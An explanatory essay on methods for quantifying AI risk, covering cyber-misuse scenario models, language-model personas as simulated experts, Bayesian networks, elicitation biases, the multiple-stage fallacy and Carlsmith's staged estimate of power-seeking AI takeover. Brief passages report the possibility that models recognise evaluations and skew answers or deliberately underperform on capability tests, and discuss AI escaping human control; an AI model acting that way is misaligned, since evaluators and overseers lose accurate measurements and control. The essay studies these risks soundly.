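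*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and the results of its nine scenarios don't add up to a total for cybercrime. Its categories allowed hundreds of combinations of attacker, target and method, so nine scenarios leave out a great deal. Some scenarios could also overlap. One covers criminals who steal and sell passwords, and its losses include ransomware attacks that use those passwords. Two others cover ransomware attacks that exploit software flaws. Anyone adding the results would have to check that the ransomware statistics behind them separate attacks that use stolen passwords from attacks that exploit software flaws.

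The models also estimate the average loss, not the chance of an exceptionally bad year. A safety case about catastrophic losses would need an estimate of that chance, which depends on how the attacks are linked, for example through a flaw in software that many companies run.

### When one language model plays five experts

Collecting estimates from people takes a lot of work. The model of ransomware attacks on small companies has ten quantities, each estimated at five levels of capability, so each of the nine cybersecurity experts had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds.

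In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human average overall and never differed from it by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the humans predicted an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. Moderate differences can produce a gap that big because the model multiplies its factors. If the simulated experts' estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 55% lower, the product would be 0.45³, or about a tenth, of the human figure.

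In the scenarios about espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the best AI of the time appeared to *reduce* risk. The simulated experts thought that unreliable tools would get in the attackers' way. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI, and this shared habit helps to explain the two odd results.

Narrowing a range can lower the average even when the best guess stays the same. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the models calculate the average as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. With a best guess of 10, narrowing the range from 1–100 to 5–15 lowers the average from 23.5 to 10. In the espionage scenario, all four main factors fell this way. Five independent experts would be unlikely to make the same change to every factor.

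A standard formula shows how little extra personas can add. If the errors of n experts have correlation ρ, averaging their answers reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent experts would:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If personas had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), five would be worth about 1.2 independent experts, and the 50 that Barrett and colleagues used in their work on safety cases would also be worth only about 1.2. Nine humans with a correlation of 0.3 would be worth about 2.6. The humans' answers aren't fully independent because, as part of the method, they discuss their first estimates before revising them.

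The simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the humans did. The paper acknowledges that this could reflect real agreement or a lack of diversity. A second round also made little difference to the quality of the estimates, perhaps because all five personas draw on the same training and so had no new information to exchange. Using models from different companies might help, but Kim and colleagues' results on shared mistakes suggest that the errors still wouldn't be independent.

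Murray and colleagues report that their simulated experts gave similar answers whichever of the two hacking benchmarks they reasoned from, with differences of at most 3.6 percentage points. This consistency is evidence that the answers aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they are accurate, because a biased estimator can be just as consistent.

Asking a language model how dangerous language models are is also somewhat circular. Jackson and colleagues warn in their workshop paper that more capable models might recognise that they are taking part in an evaluation and skew their estimates.

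The benchmark scores have a similar weakness. If testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, or if the model deliberately underperforms, every scenario that uses the scores will understate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this would outweigh any other quantity in the calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the scores are too low, in which case the true risk is 20 times the reported figure. The average risk is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.9 times the reported figure. This error affects all nine scenarios, so adding more would not reduce it.

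### Bands and interactions

Wisakanto and colleagues use broad likelihood bands, which their software tool combines into a report card covering all the assessed risks. The bands allow for error in each estimate but don't specify how the estimates depend on each other. For example, if two safeguards each fail between 1% and 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail between 0.01% and 1% of the time. If the dependence is unknown, the Fréchet bounds allow anything from 0 to 10%. Multiplying the bands therefore assumes independence, just as multiplying exact figures does.

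The framework pays more attention to interactions, where two things together create a danger that neither creates alone. Assessors look at an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge and its "affordances", such as internet access, and ask how these could combine. Separate estimates can miss such dangers entirely. For example, if skill at finding software flaws and the ability to work unsupervised each create a 1% risk of serious harm alone but a 30% risk together, adding the separate risks gives only 2%.

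Assessors who examine a system from several directions are less likely to miss a risk scenario but more likely to list the same one twice, so they need to remove duplicates before anyone combines the estimates.

### A Bayesian network for phishing

Company safety frameworks mostly avoid these calculations. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed published frameworks and found that their limits for hacking ability generally contain no probabilities. A model that falls just short of two such limits counts as safe on both, even if the two abilities are dangerous together.

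The paper proposes a Bayesian network instead and illustrates it with phishing. Its variables include how realistic AI-written messages are, how well attackers can personalise them, how far attackers can automate a campaign, and how many attacks result. A final variable could then give separate probabilities that the risk is "low", "medium", "high" or "intolerable".

Such a network also lets analysts infer effects from causes and causes from effects. If phishing attacks suddenly became more successful, they could use it to calculate whether better messages or weaker spam filters were the more likely cause. The nine cyber models are also Bayesian networks, but their simplified structure rules out some calculations of this kind, such as the probability of success at one step given success at any other.

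This flexibility requires many probabilities. Each variable needs a table with a row for every combination of the variables that affect it. If a variable has four possible states and depends on three others with four states each, its table has 64 rows, and each row needs three probabilities (the fourth follows because they add up to 1). That makes 192 numbers, or 3,072 if the variable depends on five others instead of three. An OR gate needs fewer numbers because it assumes that each cause works independently. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes then needs five numbers instead of 32.

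A standard network also can't contain a loop. For example, successful phishing leads companies to improve their filters. Phishing then becomes less successful, so attackers change their methods. Modellers can represent this loop with a separate copy of each variable for every month, but each copy adds more probabilities to the model.

Arrows between events don't reveal dependence between pieces of evidence. The paper suggests capability tests as evidence for three of its four phishing variables. If one flawed test informs all three, their estimates will be wrong together unless the network also includes a variable for the test's quality.

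An analyst can also count the same evidence twice. The paper cites an experiment in which AI researched its targets and wrote to them, and 54% clicked on the link, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. That is a 4.5-fold increase from realistic writing and personalisation combined. An analyst who attributed the full increase to each variable and multiplied the two would predict a 20-fold increase, and a click rate of more than 200%. The mistake is obvious here because a click rate can't exceed 100%, but with a lower starting rate the result would look plausible.

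Weighting experts raises the same difficulty. The paper suggests treating an expert's opinion as a small dataset whose size reflects the expert's confidence. If two experts base their opinions on the same industry report and each opinion counts as ten observations, the network will count that one report as 20 observations.

### The case for fewer parameters

The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, which draws on a meeting of 22 experts, reports that most current models assume their parameters are independent, and says this assumption is rarely justified. It still doesn't recommend modelling the dependence between every pair of parameters, because the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten pairs with five parameters to 45 with ten.

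In the ransomware model, each expert already gives 50 estimates. Asking for 45 correlations at each of five capability levels would add 225 more, and most people find correlations harder to judge than probabilities. The paper also notes that the extra numbers would themselves be uncertain, perhaps enough to defeat the purpose of including them. Some workshop participants doubted that detailed models were worth building at all with the data now available.

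A model with fewer parameters has fewer links to get wrong, but the expert then has to account for the dependence mentally. In the cyber models, for example, an attacker may move between computers many times, and the expert gives one probability for all the moves together. An expert who treats each move as independent will give a much lower figure than one who assumes that a method that worked once will work again.

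Simplifying a model therefore helps most when it merges the steps that depend on each other most. If running malicious code and evading antivirus software nearly always succeed or fail together, it is easier to answer one question about both than to answer a question about each and estimate their correlation. Merging unrelated steps also saves effort, but it hides which safeguard matters.

### How much is agreement between models worth?

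Workshop participants largely agreed that the field needs several models, since different decisions call for different ones. The workshop paper also recommends comparing models built on different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. According to the paper, agreement between the results should raise confidence in them, and differences show which assumptions matter most.

Only the first benefit requires the models to be independent. Suppose a developer starts out 50% sure that a risk is below its limit. Each risk model gives the right answer 80% of the time, and all of them report that the risk is below the limit. In the last column, there is a 50% chance that the models share so much that they would all give the same answer, right or wrong.

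| Models that agree | Confidence if they are independent | Confidence if they may share everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 86% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 85% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 82% |

If models might not be independent, agreement among ten of them is less reassuring than agreement between two. Ten independent models that are each right 80% of the time would all be right only about 11% of the time, so unanimous agreement suggests that their answers have a common source.

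Current AI risk models could share errors in many ways. The nine cyber models use the same two benchmarks, and eight use the same language model to estimate AI's effect. The groups that develop the methods also overlap. Murray, Jackson and Wisakanto co-wrote the workshop paper, and Murray and colleagues thank Wisakanto for advice or review. This overlap is normal in a small field and doesn't show that their results are wrong, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

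The workshop paper also suggests that groups could reuse standard components, such as a common description of how attackers behave. That would save work and make results easier to compare, but an error in a shared component would affect every model that used it. Groups could share definitions and still estimate probabilities separately.

Agreement on how safeguards rank is more robust than agreement on the size of a loss. According to the workshop paper, two models can disagree about the size of a loss and still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. If a shared error makes every figure ten times too low, the ranking stays the same. But a shared omission can change the ranking. For example, if no model includes attacks by insiders, all of them will undervalue background checks.

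Evidence from outside the models would be more useful than another model of the same kind. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They propose recording predictions before an "uplift study", in which researchers measure how much AI helps people with a task, and then comparing the predictions with the results. They also suggest checking predictions against security companies' data. One of their models predicts that criminals with a sufficiently capable AI would each carry out many more ransomware attacks, enough for those companies to notice. This check wouldn't depend on the experts, but attackers' methods and AI models are both changing so quickly that it would be hard to tell which caused an increase.

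## Does splitting a forecast into stages change the answer?

AI risk models split an attack into steps because experts find it easier to judge one step than a whole attack. If the experts' probabilities were consistent, the chain rule would give the same overall probability for three steps as for thirty. In practice, people's estimates depend on how a question divides up the possibilities. Splitting an event into alternatives, any one of which is enough, tends to raise the overall estimate, while splitting it into stages that must all happen can lower it.

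### Branches missing from a fault tree

In a 1978 experiment, reprinted as *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), experienced mechanics studied a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. Its seven main branches included the battery, the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group saw the same tree with three branches missing. All the cases from those branches should have moved into "all other problems", but that branch grew by only about half that much. People who weren't mechanics adjusted even less.

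The two groups of mechanics gave inconsistent answers, but we can't tell from the comparison which group was closer to the truth. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was shown as two branches.

This is a problem for a developer who relies on an "other" category to cover gaps in a list of risks. Suppose the listed routes to misuse cause 0.6 serious incidents a year, three unlisted routes cause 0.35, and minor ones cause 0.05. "Other" should then be 40% of the total. An expert who allows for only half of the three missing routes' share would put it at 22.5%. The developer would then divide the 0.6 known incidents by the remaining 77.5% and estimate 0.77 incidents a year, when the true figure is 1.

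### Why the parts add up to more than the whole

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is:

P(H, A) = s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(A))

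Here s is the support for a description, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If H consists of two mutually exclusive parts, H₁ and H₂, then:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

Naming the parts can therefore add support, and judging them separately can add more. Suppose that exactly one of three companies will suffer the next data breach, and that each has a support of 2 when named. "One of the other two" is vaguer and gets 3 rather than 4. Someone asked about each company separately would give each a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 40%, and the three answers would add up to 120%. With two companies, each would be the only alternative to the other, so the answers would add up to 100%.

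Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested these predictions on doctors and medical students. In one study, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above". The other half did the same with three more diagnoses on the list. The researchers told everyone that she had only one condition and that the probabilities should add to 100%.

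Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%, while those with the long list gave the same set of possibilities a total of 69% on average. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, averaged 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

In another study, 52 specialists in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged one of four outcomes, chosen at random:

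| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| He dies in hospital | 14% |
| He leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| He lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| He lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

To check whether people simply inflate the probability of whatever they are asked about, Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 149 medical students. Half estimated the chance that the patient would survive his hospital stay, and half estimated the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, as support theory predicts when there are only two options.

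A developer who gives four teams one category of incident each could therefore get a total that is too high, even if no incident fits two categories. The doctors' answers were visibly wrong because they added up to more than 100%, but four estimates of rare incidents might add up to 1.6% when the right total is 1%, and the sum would not look odd. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest comparing possibilities described in similar detail, instead of setting one specific possibility against a vague remainder.

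Naming examples doesn't always raise an estimate, however. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that a cheerful eight-year-old hated some types of pets. Without examples, the average answer across all the questions was 56.2%. Adding a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") barely changed the average, to 57.3%, but adding an untypical one ("horses or some other types of pets") lowered it to 44.6%.

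This result contradicts the first half of the inequality, in which people make one judgment about a more detailed description. Hadjichristidis and colleagues call that effect "not a robust phenomenon". The result does not affect the finding that separate judgments add up to too much, and risk models rely on separate judgments. But an expert asked to judge "harm through satellites, lifts or any other route" in a single question might well answer too low.

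### The pull towards equal shares

People's probability estimates are also biased towards an equal split among whatever categories they are offered. Fox and Clemen showed this in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) and called it partition dependence. They suggest that people start with equal probabilities for every category, then adjust too little for what they know.

A simple model treats the stated probability as a mixture of the person's real belief and an equal share:

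stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × (1 ÷ number of categories)

Suppose an expert really believes that a catastrophe has a 1% chance, and that w is 10% (an invented figure).

| Categories offered | Equal share | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (catastrophe or none) | 50% | 5.9% |
| 5 levels of harm | 20% | 2.9% |
| 10 levels of harm | 10% | 1.9% |

Even a weak pull toward equal shares matters for rare events, because an equal share is much larger than the probability the expert actually believes. The Delphi study of 24 AI risks offered experts five levels of harm, so an equal share for "catastrophic" was 20%. Partition dependence could have raised some of their estimates, but nobody has measured by how much.

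The effect appeared again in a large replication, but it was weaker. Fox and Rottenstreich had reported in 2003 that small changes of wording could produce it. They asked some people how likely Sunday was to be hotter than any other day of the next week, which suggests two possibilities. They asked others how likely the hottest day of the week was to be Sunday, which suggests seven. Answers moved towards one in two in the first group and one in seven in the second.

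In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (2025), Ding and Feldman repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans. Espinosa's *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (2025) reports that the replication produced eleven effect sizes. One was consistent with the original, seven were smaller but in the same direction, and two were indistinguishable from zero. Espinosa doesn't classify the eleventh. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's database entry, *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, lists the outcome as mixed.

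Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't remove the bias. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found it in people's lower and upper probabilities too. Estimating the bias and subtracting it is more promising. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) do this for online surveys in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*. They use a mixture model like the one above, but theirs also allows for people anchoring on their earlier answers.

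### Six stages to a nomination

In August 2015, Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, which he went on to win. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of getting through each stage. Multiplying the six chances gives 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this forecast as his main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He describes someone who lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a small number, which he blames on several mistakes. The concern also applies to AI risk, since Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on AI takeover multiplies probabilities for a series of stages.

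**People multiply unconditional probabilities.** A forecaster should estimate the chance of the fifth stage on the assumption that the first four have happened. A candidate who has won for months is probably stronger than people thought at the start. Suppose, using figures invented to fit the case, that there was a 20% chance Trump was a strong candidate and an 80% chance he was a weak one. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a weak one has a 40% chance. Before the race starts, Trump's chance of passing any given stage is 50%, as Silver estimated, but it rises with each stage he passes.

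| Stage | No updating | Updating half as much as needed | Full updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 54% | 58% |
| 3 | 50% | 59% | 68% |
| 4 | 50% | 64% | 77% |
| 5 | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 6 | 50% | 68% | 87% |
| All six | 1.6% | 4.6% | 11% |

Trump had already passed the first four stages when Yudkowsky wrote. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 74%. Full updating in this example gives 72%. The hidden variable is the candidate's strength, which plays the same role as uncertain capability in the hospital attack.

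Yudkowsky argues that even people who know the rule update too little, because imagining a surprise changes someone's mind less than living through it. In the middle column, a forecaster who updates half as much as needed ends up with less than half the correct total. Yudkowsky's claim is plausible, but he offers no experiment to support it.

**People ignore other routes.** Multiplying the stages' probabilities gives the chance that all of them happen, but the outcome could happen without some of them. If six stages at 70% each give a 12% chance of harm, and there is a 5% chance of harm by another route if any stage fails, the total is 16%. Yudkowsky doesn't think this played a critical role in the Trump forecast.

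People avoid extreme probabilities. If they won't go above 70% or 80% for any stage, a long enough list of stages will make any outcome look unlikely. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

| Chance of each stage | Three stages | Six stages | Twelve stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

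Partition dependence gives this last claim some experimental support. A yes-or-no question has two categories, so estimates are pulled towards 50%. With w at 10%, someone who believes that each of six stages has a 90% chance will say 86% for each, and the product falls from 0.53 to 0.40. But the same pull raises the estimate for any stage the person thinks is unlikely. If they believe that each of three stages has a 10% chance, they will say 14% for each, which makes the product nearly three times too high.

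### Is it really a fallacy?

The Trump forecast is weak evidence for a general rule. It was one forecast, and Yudkowsky picked it because it had gone badly. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, although the result was about six times as likely under a 12% forecast as under a 2% one.

Silver gave a different explanation, writing in a post quoted by Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* that the early forecasts were not based on a statistical model. His estimate had risen to about 5% by September 2015, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*, and to 12 or 13% by early January, according to Fortune (2016). In another passage from the post, quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), Silver says that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate at the start. Six stages at 70% each would have given 12%, so on that view the structure was fine and the inputs were about 20 points too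 low.

Defenders of staged forecasts usually make the same point. The chain rule is a theorem, so if the conditional probabilities are right and the outcome requires every stage, their product is right too. Calling the method a fallacy can hide this. Yudkowsky's harshest example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, which listed dozens of things that could go wrong. Several commenters replied that nobody had identified a clear error in Kaufman's figures, and that the label made it easy to dismiss them without finding one.

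One commenter suggested a possible error. If cryonics worked, it would probably be because it had become a large and successful field, which would make nearly all the failures Kaufman listed less likely at once. Most people can't adjust each of about 30 probabilities for all the others in their heads.

Critics disagree about which mistake matters most. Some think underestimating correlation is worse than missing routes, because the final outcome often can't happen without most of the stages. For example, a candidate can't be nominated without winning delegates. In the invented version of the Trump forecast, correlation alone changed the answer by a factor of seven. But which mistake is larger depends on the stages the forecast lists. If one stage in an AI forecast is "the company releases the model", the outcome could still happen if someone stole the model, and missing that route could be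 the larger error.

Judging a forecast as a whole, without splitting it into stages, can also lead to errors. Irvine (2024), in *Paradoxes and Probabilities*, studied how ordinary people judge legal claims in which the plaintiff has to prove several things. People gave equivalent answers whether there were two things to prove or four. Even when Irvine supplied the probabilities, most people averaged them and fewer than 10% multiplied. Someone who averages six independent stages, each with a 90% chance, will answer 90%, but the correct answer is 53%. Irvine also cites older experiments in which people overestimated the chance of several events all happening.

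So when a staged forecast comes out lower than a gut feeling about the whole, the gut feeling may be wrong. These experiments don't settle which is more accurate, because none of them scored staged and unstaged forecasts of the same real events. The closest thing to such evidence in the debate over Yudkowsky's post is a comment by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used stages all the time.

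### Long lists of routes

The opposite error arises when someone lists many ways for an outcome to happen. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 1% chance. The chance that at least one occurs is 9.6%. If the analyst asks a yes-or-no question about each route and the estimates rise to 5.9% each, as in the earlier table, the combined chance becomes 46%.

This distortion is much larger than the fall from 0.53 to 0.40 for six likely stages. A reluctance to give very small numbers is enough to cause it, even without bad faith. An expert who never goes below 1% will give 100 independent routes a combined chance of at least 63%, however far-fetched they are. People rarely calculate this explicitly. More often they say that things could go wrong in many ways and leave the listener to feel that one of them must happen.

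In a safety case, the direction of the error depends on which outcome the analyst splits up. If an attack needs six steps, estimates that drift towards the middle of the probability scale can make the attack look too hard and the model too safe. If safe operation needs six safeguards to work, the same drift makes the model look too dangerous. An analyst could get a preferred answer by choosing what to split, so a reviewer should ask why the analyst used that number of steps or safeguards.

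### When splitting helps

Splitting a forecast into stages is most useful when there is data on the stages but not on the whole. The Reactor Safety Study could use failure records for pumps and valves, but not for core melts. An AI developer likewise has no record of catastrophes, but it can measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often a filter misses them.

If there are no data for any of the stages, six guesses by one person may contain no more information than a single guess about the whole, and that person's habits can affect the answer six times. In that case, I expect a few broad stages to do better than many narrow ones, especially if the narrow ones depend on each other.

 

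Data on the parts can also greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose an attack has two steps, each of which works once in 100 tries, so that the whole attack works once in 10,000. To see about ten successes, testers would need 100,000 attempts at the whole attack, but only 1,000 at each step. To test the second step alone, they could start a red team inside a copy of the hospital's network. The red team would need to be as skilled as the attackers who get past the first step. If those attackers succeed at the second step one time in ten, the whole attack works once in 1,000 tries, and a test with average attackers would underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

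## What if experts reject the total implied by their own answers?

For the largest AI risks, developers often have only experts' opinions, with no test data on the individual stages or the overall risk. When an analyst multiplies an expert's probabilities for the stages, the expert sometimes rejects the product. The right response depends on the expert's reason. If the product doesn't match the expert's own view of the overall risk, the expert holds two conflicting judgments. If the expert doesn't think the harm would happen through these stages, the objection is to the model. If the expert can't answer one of the conditional questions, one of the inputs is a guess or is missing.

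### Six premises and a total of 5%

The best-documented example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report on whether, by 2070, AI systems will seek power, escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential). Carlsmith splits the question into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. The company Good Judgment later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

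| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Soares | Superforecasters (medians, May 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful AI that plans strategically is feasible | 65% | 30% | 77% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 15% | 75% | 90% | 58% |
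| 4. Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 30% | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.4% | 44% | 69% | 0.2% |
| Overall view | 5%, later over 10% | About 2% expected | 65% | Over 77% | 1% |

The lowest total from a named reviewer was the philosopher David Thorstad's, at 0.00002%.

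Carlsmith was unsure of the 5% total. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on mood. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising the total to over 10% but left the six printed figures unchanged. Anyone who copies those figures into a risk model therefore gets the 5% total that Carlsmith has abandoned. Modest changes would bring the total to 10%, such as raising the third and fifth premises from 40% to 50% and the fourth from 65% to 81%.

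### "The product is not my view of the whole"

Ben Garfinkel's six answers multiply to 0.4%. In the discussion under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he said he was surprised the figure was so small, because he had expected something closer to 2%. He thought the number of stages might have pulled it down, even if the argument does need many things to be true. Daniel Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, partly because he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy.

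Analysts should ask each expert for both an overall probability and the component probabilities, then show the expert any gap between the overall estimate and the total the components imply. Good Judgment took a similar approach, according to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Its survey asked whether the product of a forecaster's component probabilities differed significantly from their direct estimate, and in which direction. Asking some experts for the overall probability first and others for the components first would also help, since people may anchor on whichever they have just given.

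An expert's stated total can also differ from the product of their answers because they misread a question. One superforecaster's six answers multiply to 0.007%, but they gave a total of 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, but they gave a total of 15%. Both totals equal the person's answer to the fifth premise. That may be a coincidence, or they may have given a conditional probability instead of an overall one. The analyst should ask them before adjusting anything.

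If the expert understood the questions and still believes both answers, at least one of them has to change. Suppose an expert gives a first stage 10%, a second stage 10% if the first happens, and the whole 8%. The product is 1%, so the two routes to the total differ by a factor of eight. The analyst can look for the smallest changes that make the answers agree, measuring each change as a ratio, so that doubling one answer counts the same as halving another. (Formally, this minimises the sum of the squared changes in the logarithms.)

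| | Original answers | If equally unsure of all three | If twice as unsure of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| Second stage, given the first | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| Whole | 8% | 4% | 2% |

In the middle column, every answer moves by a factor of two, the cube root of eight. In the last column, the answer for the whole moves by a factor of four and the answer for each stage by only 1.4. The analyst has to ask how sure the expert is of each answer, because the result depends heavily on it.

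Treating every answer equally also once again lets an analyst move the total by choosing how many stages to list. With six stages instead of two and the same eightfold gap, the whole would fall only from 8% to 5.9%, because the six stages would absorb most of the change. When answers are close to 100%, the analyst should adjust odds instead of probabilities, because adjusting probabilities could push a stage above 100%.

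The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that inconsistent probabilities can always be replaced with consistent ones that have a lower total squared error, whatever happens. For example, if someone gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, changing both to 50% reduces the total squared error from 0.52 to 0.50 in either case. His result doesn't guarantee that the ratio adjustment above will reduce the error, and consistent answers can still be badly wrong. The expert should see the adjusted figures and be free to refuse them.

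### "These stages are not how I think it would happen"

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects to dividing the estimate into stages. He argues that people who want to look reasonably uncertain will drift towards 50% for each stage. Six stages then multiply to about 1.6% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

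Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a three-premise version, whose probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% also multiply to about 5%. But Carlsmith had deliberately made the versions consistent, so their agreement is not an independent check. Another version asked about avoiding catastrophe, but Soares replied that this changed nothing important. Humanity avoids Carlsmith's scenario if any one premise fails, so a forecaster who is unsure about each premise will still arrive at a high total probability of survival.

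Soares wanted a list of things that must all go right. As an illustration, he listed at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. He stressed that the numbers were not his own estimates.

Carlsmith replied with a serious objection, that humanity might survive even if at least one of the three is missing. If the chance of survival in that case is 30% (an invented figure), the total chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or 46%. Soares's list leaves out routes to survival, just as Carlsmith's six premises leave out some routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith also argued that some claims do require many separate things to happen, such as the claim that someone will win the lottery shortly before a shark attack and a lightning strike. If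 one factor drives several stages, he would make it a separate premise.

Soares then made his own estimates using both structures. He put the probability of catastrophe at 77% with three stages and 69% with six, and attributed part of the difference to the multiple-stage fallacy. Moving from three stages to six raised the implied chance of avoiding catastrophe by about a third, from 23% to 31%.

An analyst facing this complaint should let the expert redraw the stages while keeping the outcome and date fixed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, divides the argument differently from Carlsmith. His third premise compares how hard it is to build two kinds of system. The review instead considers whether some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and separately whether they will seek power. It matches its claims to Carlsmith's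 but notes that they are not identical. A probability for one version of "misalignment" therefore can't be used in the other chain. The two models can be compared only at points they share, such as permanent disempowerment.

Experts' arguments can differ in structure as well as wording. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that disagreements about existential risk came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about causes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun gave three parallel arguments that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, made a single nested argument. Six fixed stages would fit neither man's argument, although what people say in an interview may differ from how they reached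 their opinion.

Redrawing can also mean adding a term for whatever the stages leave out. Eli Lifland's answers to Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 30%, and he put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%. The extra 5 to 10 points cover everything outside the six premises. The larger figure already includes the 30%, so adding the two would count Carlsmith's scenario twice.

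Sometimes no one can merge the two remaining structures, and the analyst should then report both. If one gives 5%, the other gives 30% and the expert finds them equally plausible, the average is 17.5%, but a reader also needs the two separate figures to see how much the estimate depends on the choice of model.

### "I cannot answer this conditional question"

Some reviewers struggled to say what they were estimating. In his full review, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel found it hard to give the central hypothesis a probability because he couldn't picture the resulting world or how the AI systems would exert power in it. He asked whether humanity would count as having lost power in a society run by computer copies of human minds. Carlsmith answered that this depended partly on whether people had intended the change.

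One superforecaster gave two sets of probabilities, for two meanings of "strategic awareness". Carlsmith averaged them so that this person would not distort the median. But the average of answers to two different questions may not be a good answer to either. Settling the definition or keeping both forecasts would be better.

When the definition is clear but the condition is hard to imagine, the analyst can calculate the conditional probability from two overall probabilities. If an expert can't say how likely humanity would be to lose power after AI had caused $1 trillion of damage, the analyst can ask for the overall probability of each event. Nearly any loss of power on that scale would involve the damage, so dividing the probability of the loss of power by the probability of the damage gives the conditional probability. Carlsmith's first four premises, for example, multiply to 13.5% and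 the first five to 5.4%. Dividing 5.4% by 13.5% gives 40%, his answer to the fifth premise. The analyst can't use a conditional probability found this way to check the total, because it came from the total.

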